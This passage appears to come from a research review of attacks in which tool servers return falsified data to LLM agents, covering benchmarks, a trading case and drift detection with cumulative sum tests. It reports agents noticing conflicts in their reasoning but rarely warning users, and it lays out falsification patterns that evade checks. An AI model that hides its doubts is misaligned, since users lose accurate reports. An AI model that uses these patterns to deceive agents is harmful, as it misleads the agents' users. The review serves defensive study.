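*p* sets the size of the error, *d* sets its direction, and *s* is +1 to keep the sign or −1 to reverse it. For plausible errors, *p* was between 1 and 100. If *p* is 20, then *r* is 1.2. The agent sees 126 if the error goes up and 87.5 if it goes down, or −126 and −87.5 if the sign is also reversed. The agent counts as adopting the false result if its final answer is the number it saw.

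Agents adopted 56.3% of false results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it, for an overall average of 35.5%. A reversed sign reveals the error because two positive numbers cannot have a negative product. To see that a positive result such as 126 is wrong, the agent has to estimate or calculate the product itself. An attacker would keep the sign, so 56.3% is a better guide to a deliberate attack than the overall figure. When the sign was kept, agents adopted 20.5% of false sums and 64.4% of false products.

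The factor stayed the same for each problem, so an agent that reran its program got the same false number and might take that as confirmation. In one respect this corruption was easier to notice than a real attack would be, because it changed every number the program printed, while an attacker could alter only the answer. An agent that printed its inputs would have seen 12.5 come back as 15.

Putting the false number in the user's message instead of a tool result reduced average adoption across six models from 40.2% to 1.8%. The agents had no executor in that condition, which may have led them to do the arithmetic themselves. In search, moving the false content to the user's message made little difference.

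### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents often made more tool calls when results were false, which suggests that they had noticed a problem. For more direct evidence, Yang and colleagues selected runs in which the agent adopted a false result and checked whether it questioned that result in its final written reasoning.

Among these runs with the code executor, Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict in 96.0% and the correct value in 64.2%, but warned the user in only 6.9%. The smaller Qwen3-30B-Think mentioned the correct value in 73.0% of its runs and never warned the user. Some of the counted conflicts concerned formatting or rounding rather than a suspicion that the number was false. The GPT models' reasoning contained far fewer doubts, but OpenAI provides only summaries of it.

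Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the answers that used false content contained a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of these warnings, and the rate for the other models was 1.5%. A user who reads only the final answer would therefore rarely learn that the agent had doubts. An application that also monitored the agent's reasoning could detect some of these doubts, at least for models that expose their reasoning in full.

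### What prompts and labels achieved

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the agent to compare tool results with its own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts to the user. The table gives the average percentage adoption rate for false results, with percentage accuracy when the tool results were correct in brackets.

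| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 (94.2) | 39.0 (68.1) | 40.2 (99.8) |
| Compare | 67.6 (90.9) | 29.3 (63.7) | 31.2 (100.0) |
| Verify | 70.0 (94.2) | 35.2 (69.9) | 30.4 (99.9) |
| Disclose | 72.0 (93.3) | 38.0 (66.4) | 38.6 (99.9) |

"Compare" reduced adoption most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct results. "Verify" lowered adoption with every tool while leaving accuracy about the same. Its effect varied widely by model. With the code executor, it cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29.1 percentage points and left Gemma-4-31B's almost unchanged.

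The researchers also attached reliability labels to false search results and told the agents to take them into account. A "low" label reduced average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, a small effect for an explicit warning, while a "high" label left it nearly unchanged at 74.9%. A malicious tool server would label its own results reliable, so the label would have to come from another source.

Further training helped little. Teaching models to prefer answers that resisted false results lowered adoption of those results by at most 4.7 percentage points. More promisingly, simple classifiers using the internal activations of three models could separate correct from false code results almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues then shifted the activations in the corresponding direction. This generally reduced adoption, but the strongest shift also lowered accuracy on correct results. The activations evidently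 contained information about the corruption that the models did not use, although scaling every printed number may have made the corruption unusually easy to detect.

### ToxicBench and the value of a second attempt

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied how much it helps for an agent to check a result it distrusts. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent questions about data tables. A program between the agent and its tool runs the real query, then changes the answer before the agent sees it, while the table stays correct. For example, the table lists Store B with the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent reads that Store A earned this amount. Checking whether $450,000 is a reasonable figure does not help because only the store name is wrong, so the agent has to look at the rows again.

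Tao and Yin tested a GPT model on 118 tasks in three common agent frameworks. It solved between 92% and 99% of the tasks when tool results were correct, and false results lowered this by 26 to 39 percentage points. The drop would probably have been larger, but in 14% to 26% of the runs meant to include a false result, the agent never made a call that the program could corrupt. In 27% to 53% of the runs that did include one, depending on the framework, the agent adopted the false answer without noticing or checking anything.

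The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at each task. Only the first suitable tool result was false. The success rates were as follows.

| Method | Success with one false result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Plain retry, without the first answer | 100% |
| Second attempt told to check the first answer | 90% |
| Both attempts given a checklist, second told to check | 97% |

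A plain retry did at least as well as an explicit check. The second attempt read correct data whether or not the prompt mentioned checking, so the agent did not need to suspect an error. Automatic scoring may explain part of the gap between the two methods. When two people marked a sample of 20 tasks by hand, both methods scored 100%, while the automatic scorer had given the explicit check 80%. The extra attempt roughly doubled the running time in each case.

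The tables were small and mostly synthetic. The numerical ones had 4 to 12 rows, so an agent could read a whole table in one call. In a large company database, an agent would have to rely on further summaries, and recovery might be harder.

### When the check is false too

A malicious tool server might return more than one false result, so Tao and Yin ran a version in which each suitable result had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being false. They collected 1,572 runs, each with two attempts. In 101 of these runs, the agent ran a relevant check after seeing a false result but still gave the false answer.

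In 78 of these 101 runs, every follow-up check also returned false data, so the checks a careful user would ask for confirmed the error. In the other 23 runs, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the researchers could automatically match that data to the correct answer in only one run, so these runs don't show that the agents ignored the right answer. At the 100% setting, the scorer found no agent that adopted a false answer without checking or noting a problem, yet every method still produced some false answers, a failure that can't be detected by counting how often agents check their results.

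A smaller experiment isolated the role of the evidence. It used 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, the last with 17,379 rows. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered each question from a false result. It gave the false answer all 24 times, despite a general warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate. The researchers then gave the model a fresh result for the same query and had it either review its earlier work or start again without seeing that work. They ran each version twice per question.

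| Second stage | Correct with a true result | Correct with a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Review earlier work | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The only run that failed with true data kept requesting more rows until it reached its limit. In every other run, the outcome depended entirely on the evidence the model received.

In the false condition, the model could still have found the correct answer, because the original rows and all other queries returned correct data. For example, it could have exposed a false average by querying the sum and the count. It made no such check in any of the 48 reviews, but accepted the fresh result and stopped.

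### What makes a check independent

A check helps only if its evidence does not come from the corrupted source. If an agent reruns the query on the same tool server, or calls a different tool on that server, the attacker decides what the check finds. Tao and Yin distinguish a fresh calculation from what they call source independence, in which the check uses a different table, cache or authority. None of their main tasks offered a source-independent check, but agents could still recover because the original table behind the tool remained correct.

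An agent that suspects a travel server of quoting false prices would have to check the price with the airline or another booking service. Somebody has to connect that second source in advance. It must not get its data from the first, because two price tools that query the same database will return the same false price.

Good evidence also doesn't help if the agent fails to ask for it. In October 2026, the RITE benchmark tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on e-commerce tasks built from the workflows and logs of working industrial platforms. The researchers stopped recorded runs at 167 points and continued from each point in three versions, in which the tool returned a correct value, a false value with no warning, or an explicit failure. Calling the original tool again returned correct data, so the agent could always recover.

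The models succeeded in 72% to 83% of cases when the tool returned correct values, but in only 28% to 40% when it returned false values with no error message. Open failures did less damage, with success rates of 51% to 56%, because an agent can tell from an error message that it needs to do something. The models noticed and acted on only 21% to 34% of the silent errors. In those runs, the success rate was 65.5% if the agent called the original tool again and 38.7% if it did not.

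Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a step in which the model assessed whether each tool result was trustworthy. Three models noticed more errors and called the original tool more often, but final success improved only a little, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not improve. Some agents in the main test obtained usable evidence but did not use it correctly. One recovered the correct times of comments in a live broadcast, but then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and picked the wrong comment.

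### Random errors and chosen ones

None of these experiments had an attacker who wanted a particular outcome. Yang and colleagues chose the sizes of their numerical errors at random, and Tao and Yin designed theirs to cover different kinds of mistake. The RITE errors imitate changes in business data and software. The results measure how easily agents accept false values in general, and a deliberate attack could do better or worse.

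An attacker can choose the errors that agents rarely notice. In RITE, the models noticed 34.2% of errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range, but only 9.9% of those that replaced a category with a broader or narrower one. The models' success rate fell to 14.0% with these category errors. An agent can spot a wrong category only by comparing it with the rest of the user's data. An attacker who can falsify descriptions and labels as well as amounts can therefore get more false data past an agent than the arithmetic tests suggest.

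However, an attacker usually needs the agent to make a specific decision, and a false value does not always change what the agent decides. According to a language model used as a judge, 65.6% of the shifted numbers in the RITE cases would have altered the business outcome. In one case where the outcome did not change, the true and false average viewing times were 64 and 77 seconds, both above the workflow's 60-second threshold. An attacker who falsifies a single result has to know or guess where such a threshold lies, but one whose tool server answers many calls can try different values and see how the agent responds.

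## How false results add up over a long session

Over a long session, a tool server's earlier answers may still influence how the agent handles later ones, so false results can build on each other. Repeating the same false result can also do increasing damage. If a false price makes an agent overpay by $10 per booking, the user has lost $500 after 50 bookings, even if the agent remembers nothing between them.

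### How one false value affects later steps

Suppose an agent orders parts for a factory every week, and a malicious tool server that supplies delivery statistics favours supplier A.

1. **A false value shapes a decision.** The server reports that A delivers 4% of its orders late, when the true figure is 9%. Supplier B's true figure is 6%, so the agent orders from A.
2. **The decision changes what the agent asks next.** The agent now requests A's catalogue and order status, and stops asking B for quotes. It sees less of the data that could have corrected the error.
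3. **The conclusion enters the agent's notes.** The agent writes that A is the more reliable supplier, but leaves out the figure and its source.
4. **The agent reads later results in the light of its notes.** When an order from A arrives late, the agent treats the delay as an exception.

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) separates two channels in this process. The information channel is the false data the agent reads now, as in step 1. The memory channel is the earlier false conclusions the agent carries forward, as in steps 3 and 4. The information channel closes as soon as the server returns true data or the user removes the server. The memory channel can stay open after that, because the agent's notes remain and no longer show where the claim came from.

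*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* offers some evidence for step 4. It tested seven frontier models in 105 scenarios in which the agent's memory contained a bias, such as impatience or concern about costs, that did not apply to the task. The biased memories still altered the agents' tool calls. No tool server had planted these biases, so the experiment does not show that false tool results easily get into memory.

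### Four patterns over time

The following formula describes a falsified number:

*y*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *b*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the true value at call *t*, *b*ₜ is the false amount the server adds, and *y*ₜ is what the agent reads. The patterns differ in how *b*ₜ changes from call to call. In the examples below, a travel server is set up to steer the agent toward a hotel that costs $210 a night, while an equally good rival costs $200.

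| Pattern | False amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | The same on every call | The server always takes $15 off, so its hotel looks cheaper from the first search |
| Growing bias | A little larger on each call | The server takes off $1, then $2, then $3, and its hotel first looks cheaper on the eleventh search |
| Sudden switch | Zero until a date or call count, then large | The server quotes true prices for a month, then takes $40 off |
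| Selective falsification | Zero unless a false value would change the decision | The server quotes $199 when the rival costs $200, and the true price when its hotel is already cheaper or the gap is too wide to close plausibly |

A sudden switch is delayed activation applied to data. Selective falsification requires the fewest false values, but the attacker has to know or guess what the agent is deciding. With a growing bias, each value looks normal beside the previous one. An agent that compares a new price only with its own notes may miss the bias because the earlier prices it recorded were also false.

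### Twenty-three turns of investment advice

*Sell Me This Stock*, the latest version of *AgentDrift*, tested constant bias in long conversations. An agent advised an investor over 23 turns. In each turn, it called tools for market data and news, then recommended a short list of stocks. The researchers ran every conversation twice on each of eight language models, once with correct tool data and once with manipulated data.

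According to the earlier version, which covered seven models, the set-up used ten investors and ten stocks, and each stock had a risk score *r* from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The manipulated tool returned 6 − *r*, so Tesla's score fell from 5 to 1 and Procter & Gamble's rose from 1 to 5. The tool also made risky stocks look less volatile and more profitable, did the reverse for safe ones, and added a high-risk fund with a false low score. The news tool added headlines that supported the false scores. All of this manipulation continued unchanged from the first turn to the last.

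The agents often reasoned correctly from the false data. One investor wanted low risk, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for stocks with a score of 2 or less. With true data, it recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With false data, it applied the same rule and recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, all of which had a true score of 4.

#### How much harm the false data caused

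Across the eight models, 65% to 99% of turns in the manipulated conversations contained an unsuitable recommendation, meaning at least one stock too risky for the investor's stated profile. This range overstates the effect of the manipulation because the agents also made many unsuitable recommendations with true data. In the seven-model version, 46% to 78% of turns in clean conversations contained one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 78.3% in clean conversations to 92.6% in manipulated ones.

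The small number of stocks partly explains the high starting point. Only four of the ten were safe enough for a cautious investor, so any list of five broke the rule. Wu and colleagues also measured how far each recommendation exceeded the investor's limit, and this excess rose for all seven models. When they judged suitability by the risk investors had accepted in their earlier choices, the clean rates were lower and the manipulation had a larger effect.

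The false data barely changed scores on a standard quality measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares the agent's list with expert rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 with true data and 0.723 with false data, so an operator who tracked only NDCG would have seen almost nothing wrong. NDCG gives credit for stocks that experts consider useful, whether or not they suit the particular investor. When Wu and colleagues gave unsuitable stocks no credit, the models' scores with false data were only 51% to 74% of their scores with true data.

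#### Whether the agents questioned the data

In the latest version, no agent disputed the data in any of the 1,840 manipulated turns. When the agents cited a risk score, they repeated the false number 80% of the time.

In the earlier version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged in about five of its 230 turns that a score seemed to be the wrong way round, but used the data anyway. In 79% of the turns in which it cited Tesla's false score of 1, it described 1 as the highest risk. It evidently had prior information that Tesla was a risky stock, and it reversed the scale to make the tool result fit. It did not do this for Amazon, about which its expectations were weaker.

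Wu and colleagues point out that developers tell such agents to rely on tool results so that the agents do not invent facts. The agents were therefore behaving as intended when they trusted the data.

Making the agent more suspicious did not solve the problem. *Sell Me This Stock* reports that asking the agent to verify its work failed because the check used the same false data. A cross-check against the model's own knowledge flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns on one frontier model, but the model's recommendations were no more suitable overall. Changing the model's internal activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. As in the experiments with single false results, a model could detect a problem without acting on it.

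### How much came from memory

To separate the two channels, Wu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with every combination of true or false tool data and clean or contaminated memory. At the start of each turn, they replaced the agent's memory with a copy from the other conversation where necessary. The last column shows how much the recommended list differed from the one in the clean run, where 0 means the lists were identical.

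| Tool data | Memory | Turns with unsuitable advice | Difference from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Clean | 78.3% | 0 |
| False | Clean | 94.8% | 0.314 |
| True | Contaminated | 83.0% | 0.186 |
| False | Contaminated | 92.6% | 0.384 |

False data from the information channel produced about as much unsuitable advice with clean memory as the full attack did. Contaminated memory alone raised the rate of unsuitable advice by about five percentage points.

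The memory channel's effect on the lists is harder to judge because the model's answers varied from run to run. Wu and colleagues calculate that the effect was 49% as large as the full attack's, but two clean runs differed by 0.174. The 0.186 for contaminated memory is barely higher, so much of it may be ordinary variation.

The same problem affects the finding that biased headlines alone shifted the agent's recommendations. The difference was 0.176, and the rate of unsuitable advice was 78.7%, compared with 78.3% in the clean run. These results are weak evidence that slanted news without false numbers can change an agent's advice.

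The harm also started early instead of building up over time. Unsuitable advice appeared in the first turn for 69 of the 70 combinations of model and investor. For five of the seven models, the recommendations differed less from those in the clean run in the second half of the conversation than in the first.

The design left little room for errors to build up, however. Each turn started with a fresh agent that received only the new message and a memory with four fields: risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent decisions. The investor's messages came from a recorded dataset, so a bad recommendation could not change what the investor said next. The agent also followed a fixed sequence of tool calls, which mostly ruled out the second step of the process described above. An agent that plans its own research and keeps long notes might build up more errors.

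The memory channel did affect one conversation. An investor started with a low risk tolerance, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded in both runs. In the third turn, the investor chose Merck, a moderately risky stock. The agent left the profile unchanged in the clean run but raised the risk tolerance to moderate in the manipulated run, because its list of recent decisions there contained Simon Property and Amazon. The agent had itself recommended both stocks on the basis of false scores, and it treated them as evidence of what the investor wanted. When the investor chose Tesla in the twelfth turn, the agent raised the risk tolerance to moderate in the clean run and to high in the manipulated run, and this difference lasted until the end of the conversation.

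### Weaker and less frequent falsification

Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less aggressive manipulation. In one experiment, each turn had a set chance of containing false data. Unsuitable advice appeared in 82.2% of turns when the chance was 25%, in 90.9% when it was 50%, and in 92.6% when every turn contained false data. The agent's memory differed from its memory in the clean run by about as much at 25% as at 75%. The researchers infer that true data rarely corrected a false memory once it had formed.

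Another experiment varied how far the risk scores moved towards their reversed values, while the false headlines stayed at full strength. At a quarter of the way, 80.9% of turns contained unsuitable advice, which is close to the clean rate. At halfway, the rate was 96.1%, so the effect appeared rather abruptly between those two points.

Small errors can still do considerable harm, so an attacker does not have to make Tesla look like the safest stock on the list. When the researchers changed each risk score by at most one point, made smaller changes to the other figures and removed the false headlines, the agent gave unsuitable advice in 93.9% of turns. The severity measure rose about 61% as much as under the full attack.

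### A trading server that turns malicious

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested a sudden switch to false data. They connected a trading agent to a fake MCP server that returned real data until a set date, then falsified prices and news. The tool for placing trades kept working.

On 22 October, the server listed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, both down about 60% in one day. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day, the server listed them at about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything to secure its apparent profit. Both decisions made sense given the prices it received. On 24 October, it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

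This last error is an unusual failure of the memory channel. The server supplied false prices, but the agent itself lost track of a sale it had made. The account covers only one sequence of events, so it does not show how often such confusion occurs or whether the false prices caused it. A 60% fall in one day is also not subtle, and a simple limit on daily price changes would have caught it.

#### False account data

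The researchers also falsified what the agent read about its own holdings by altering the interface it used to look them up. A malicious brokerage server could return the same false answers. The researchers tested adaptive agents, which choose their own tools as they work, and procedural agents, which follow fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading.

The interface always reported that the adaptive agent owned none of a particular stock. The agent therefore bought the stock, saw a reported holding of zero again, and bought more. If an agent buys *q* shares each time, it owns *nq* shares after *n* decisions while the interface still reports zero, so the error grows by *q* shares with every trade.

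The procedural agent received the opposite false result, a constant positive shareholding, so it kept trying to sell shares it no longer had. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The market was rising, and the agent began with $5,000 and ended with $1,928.82.

In a further test, the researchers added fake trades at intervals to the files that stored the agents' trading history. This attacker is stronger than a malicious tool server, which normally cannot edit such files. The test is still useful because the market data remained accurate throughout, which isolates the effect of false memory. The agents performed gradually worse, with no single large failure.

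The table gives total returns over the month, in per cent.

| What the researchers falsified | Agent | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Adaptive | 11.59 | 5.26 |
| News | Procedural | No matching figure | 5.83 |
| Reported holdings | Adaptive | 7.81 | 9.83 |
| Reported holdings | Procedural | 0.91 | −61.02 |
| Stored trading history | Adaptive | 7.81 | 1.88 |
| Stored trading history | Procedural | 0.99 | −0.17 |

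The adaptive agent's clean return was 11.59% with access to real news and 7.81% without it. False news cut the 11.59% return by more than half. Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent resisted false news because its 5.83% return was close to its clean result. But elsewhere they report clean returns of 0.91% and 0.99% for that agent, so the comparison does not support their conclusion.

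The adaptive agent's return rose when it received false account data, because the stock it kept buying went up. Its largest holding grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio at its peak. A user who looked only at profit would have considered the attack month a success and missed the much greater risk.

These results all come from replaying one month, 1 to 31 October, with $5,000 in starting capital and no trading fees. The adaptive agent's clean return of 7.81% is equivalent to about 150% a year, which suggests the month was unrepresentative. The tables give one figure per condition and no range across repeated runs, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The 61% loss is still convincing because it is large and its cause is clear.

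### Falsifying only what matters

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) provide some evidence on which lies work at which moment. They gave a trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini real market data for 15 US stocks and added fabricated information to its news. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Fabricated information succeeded in 62% of cases and injected instructions in 14%.

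Success depended heavily on what the agent had planned to do. A false panel of technical indicators changed the decision in 91% of cases when the agent had planned to do nothing, but in only 12% when it had planned to buy. The real indicators in the agent's context already supported buying, so the false ones added little. Fabricated reports of a dramatic event at the company succeeded in 69% and 100% of cases in the two situations. The two groups contained different stocks, ten in one and five in the other, so the agent's plan may not explain the whole difference.

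The attacker in this study could only post text in public and could not see the agent's plans. The operator of a tool server that offered both prices and trading would see the agent's queries and orders. The operator could return true data until the agent was considering the relevant stock, then choose the kind of false data most likely to succeed.

Larger models offered partial protection. False indicator panels no longer worked against GPT-4o, but fabricated events still succeeded in 93% of cases. GPT-5 did no better against fabricated events.

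Selective results can mislead an agent even when every item is genuine. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) proposes a test that gives an agent two mirrored sets of five documents, one leaning each way, and measures how far six later decisions differ. A search server that always ranked favourable reviews first would create a one-sided context, and comparing its results with the original documents would reveal no false statement.

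#### Brief attacks with lasting or wide effects

Other trading studies show that a brief falsification can be enough to cause harm. Wang and Saxena describe an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues in which altering headlines for a single day, using hidden text and lookalike characters, lowered a trading system's annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. They also describe AutoRedTrader, which rewrote its misinformation in response to the victim agent's behaviour and succeeded in 26.67% of cases on Bitcoin data. The rewrites were meant to find more effective text rather than to increase an error gradually.

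False results can also add up across agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the same two researchers found that three language models sold their whole position in response to one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. A popular tool server could have a similar reach, since one false value would go to every agent that asked for it. The researchers also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, none of which both verified the origin of a news item and compared it with other sources before acting.

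### Running up costs

The cost attack by Zhou and colleagues also builds up over many calls, but it uses false claims about the task's progress instead of false data about the world.

Their server added two arguments to a tool: a step number and a long list that served no purpose. When the agent supplied both correctly, the server reported progress and requested the next step. If the agent shortened the list, the server asked for a correction and did not advance the step number. It returned the true result only after the final step. Each reply made the next call look like a normal part of an unfinished task.

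The number of calls matters because providers limit the length of each output. Under the limit in these experiments, an attack on a single output could waste at most 16,384 tokens, while an attack spread over five calls could waste 81,920. On one benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 81,830 tokens per query on average, compared with 260 normally. The attack also increased energy use by a factor of 100 to 560.

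Unlike slow data manipulation, this attack adds cost only until the task ends, and the agent doesn't form a false belief that carries over into later tasks. Shen and colleagues list the general problem as "denial of wallet" in their catalogue of MCP threats. A limit on calls or spending per task would contain the attack, but would do little against a false price that the agent reads once.

### How much of the evidence concerns gradual change

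None of the experiments above made the false amount grow during a session. They tested the other patterns:

- **Constant bias:** the main experiment in *Sell Me This Stock* and the false holdings in *TradeTrap*.
- **Intermittent falsification:** the experiments by Wu and colleagues in which only some turns were false, and the fake trades that Yan and colleagues added at intervals.
- **Sudden change:** the fake MCP server in *TradeTrap* and the fabricated headlines.

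The closest evidence for selective falsification is Wang and Saxena's finding that an attack's success depends on the agent's plans. However, they tested single decisions and did not test a server that chose when to falsify results.

Descriptions of gradual attacks are easier to find than tests of them. Besides its entry on planning drift, the catalogue by Shen and colleagues describes a two-month scenario. At first, a note-taking server asks about 50 times a day for permission to save notes. In the third week it asks for access to email drafts, and in the second month it asks to delete all notes, which the user approves out of habit. The requests gradually become more dangerous, but the attack targets the user's attention and doesn't require the server to falsify data.

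*Inherited Goal Drift* provides some evidence that agents do not drift easily from their goals. Recent models in a simulated stock-trading environment mostly kept to their goals under adversarial pressure, although this robustness was brittle. The result offers limited reassurance about slow data manipulation, because an agent can keep its goal and still make bad decisions from false data.

Wu and colleagues' tests of different manipulation strengths indirectly suggest what a growing bias might do. The rate of unsuitable advice was near normal at a quarter of the full manipulation and near its maximum at half. A server that slowly increased the bias might therefore have little effect for many turns and then a large effect within a few. But each conversation used a single strength throughout, so no agent encountered a changing bias. A direct test would compare a growing bias with a constant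 one of the same average size, using an agent that keeps its own notes and chooses its own next queries.

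## Detecting a slow shift in tool data

Factory inspectors add up small deviations over time to find machines that are slowly drifting out of adjustment. The same method can also detect a growing bias in tool data, but only if the agent's operator has something trustworthy to compare the data with.

### Why checks on single results miss it

Suppose the true price of an item stays constant, but a tool server raises the price it reports by 0.2% with each call. The operator's rule rejects any price that differs from the previous one by more than 1%, so it never rejects the inflated prices. After 60 calls, the reported price is 12.7% too high (1.002⁶⁰ ≈ 1.127). A 0.1% limit would catch this server, but it would also reject many real price changes.

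A check over the whole session has to keep earlier values, and it should store them outside the agent's notes, which may leave out the figures. It also needs a reference that the server does not control, since the ToxicBench experiments showed that rechecking against corrupted evidence only confirms the error. The reference has to describe the same thing as the server's data. For example, another site's price for a room with breakfast is a poor reference for the same room without it. Monitoring the quality of the agent's output is no substitute for this check, because the standard quality score barely changed when Wu and colleagues falsified stock data.

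### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, often called CUSUM, in 1954. The version below appears in work on industrial plants by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016):

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*r*ₜ| − *d*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*

Here *r*ₜ is the gap between the value at call *t* and the reference, *d* is the gap the operator tolerates, and *h* is the alarm threshold. The sum *S* starts at zero. It rises when the gap is larger than *d* and falls when the gap is smaller, but never below zero, so a server can't use a long honest period to offset larger gaps later. The sum resets to zero after an alarm.

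In the example above, let the reference be the true price from an independent source, with *d* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 percentage points.

| Call | Price too high by (%) | Sum *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 3.63 |
| 9 | 1.81 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 6.47 |

The test raises an alarm at call 10, when the price is 2.0% off, but this result depends on the reference. If the operator instead compares each price with the one from the previous call, each gap is 0.2%, which is less than *d*, so the sum stays at zero and the test never raises an alarm.

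In the previous section's four patterns of falsification, a travel server promotes a hotel that really costs $210 a night while a rival costs $200. The results below come from running the test on these patterns, with the same settings and the true price as the reference.

| Pattern | False amount | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | $15 off every quote | At the first quote |
| Growing bias | $1 off, then $2, then $3 | At the sixth quote, five before the hotel first looks cheaper |
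| Sudden switch | $40 off after a month of true prices | At the first false quote |
| Selective falsification | $11 off, only when it changes the decision | None, if at least ten true quotes separate the false ones |

A single quote of $199 adds 4.7 to the sum, just short of the threshold, and ten true quotes bring the sum back to zero. A limit on the gap from the reference, such as 3%, would catch this server at once. The cumulative sum test is good at finding small errors that persist, so an operator would want both checks.

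### Noise, real price changes and false alarms

An unaltered price rarely matches a reference exactly. If the gap varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1%, its average size, ignoring sign, is about 0.8%, which is more than the tolerated 0.5%. The sum therefore rises even when nobody has falsified anything, and the operator gets a false alarm about every 18 calls.

One remedy is to raise *d* to 1, so that the sum tends to fall back towards zero when the server reports honest prices. In the noise-free example, the alarm then comes two calls later, when the price is 2.4% off. However, a server can now overstate every price by 1% indefinitely.

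A better remedy is to keep the sign of each gap and run two sums, one for prices that are too high and one for prices that are too low. Random gaps then mostly cancel out. With the original *d* and *h*, a false alarm occurs about once every 465 calls instead of every 18, and in the noise-free example the alarm still comes at call 10. This calculation assumes the noise at one call is unrelated to the noise at the next. If the reference updates late, several gaps in a row will have the same sign and false alarms will be more common.

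Real price changes can trigger false alarms when the reference is out of date. If the operator compares new prices with last month's and the true price has risen by 2%, the sum grows by 1.5 at every call and the alarm comes at the fourth. A live reference avoids this, but the extra queries cost money. The operator can save money by checking only some calls, but in the worked example, checking every tenth call would delay the alarm until call 20, when the price is 4.1% off.

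Two honest sources may also consistently differ. If a second booking site adds a 1% fee, the sum grows by 0.5 per call and crosses the threshold at call 11. The operator can measure the usual gap during a trusted period and subtract it, although an attacker may try to influence that measurement.

An alarm shows that the gap has changed, but not why. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift in a deployed system can come from the users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system or the tools. Finding the cause takes someone's time, so the number of false alarms matters a great deal. Urbina and colleagues recommend reporting the average time between false alarms instead of a percentage. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms a day for an operator who makes 10,000 checks a day.

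Detector settings that suit one system may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative sum test on dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another measure detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also flagged 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues that did not drift. Part of the poor result comes from the monitor's design, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the drift began at turn 34. The experiment tested drift in conversations, not falsified tool data. A price is easier to monitor because its gap from a reference price has a clear meaning.

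### What a patient attacker achieved in a water plant

The closest experiments on slow falsification come from industrial plants. A monitor there predicts each sensor reading from a physical model, then tests the gap between the prediction and the reading. Urbina and colleagues reviewed dozens of such methods and found that the vast majority tested each gap without using earlier ones.

Researchers compared both kinds of test in a room-sized water treatment plant. Their attacker knew the model, the test and the threshold, and always stayed below the threshold, so the detection rate was zero by definition. The researchers therefore measured how far the attacker could move a value in a given time, and compared that with the average time between false alarms.

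In one experiment, the attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, so that the tank would overflow before the reported level reached the shut-off point. The tank had 0.3 metres to spare. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. When the monitor tested each reading separately, preventing a large spill required a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. With the cumulative sum test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill.

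The attacker did better against the plant's control of acidity, which is harder to predict. A pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes, and given enough time the attacker could push it that low whichever model the monitor used. This took more than five minutes with the best model and less than three with the other two. Better predictions therefore gave the plant's staff more time to notice the problem by other means.

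The attacker in these experiments could keep adding error because the model predicted each reading partly from earlier readings, which were false. Even after the sum reaches the threshold, the attacker can add an error of *d* at every step, and these errors build up. Checking every call against an independent reference is a much stronger defense because it limits the total error instead of the rate at which the error grows. In the price example, a server can avoid the alarm indefinitely only by staying within about 0.5% of the true price on average.

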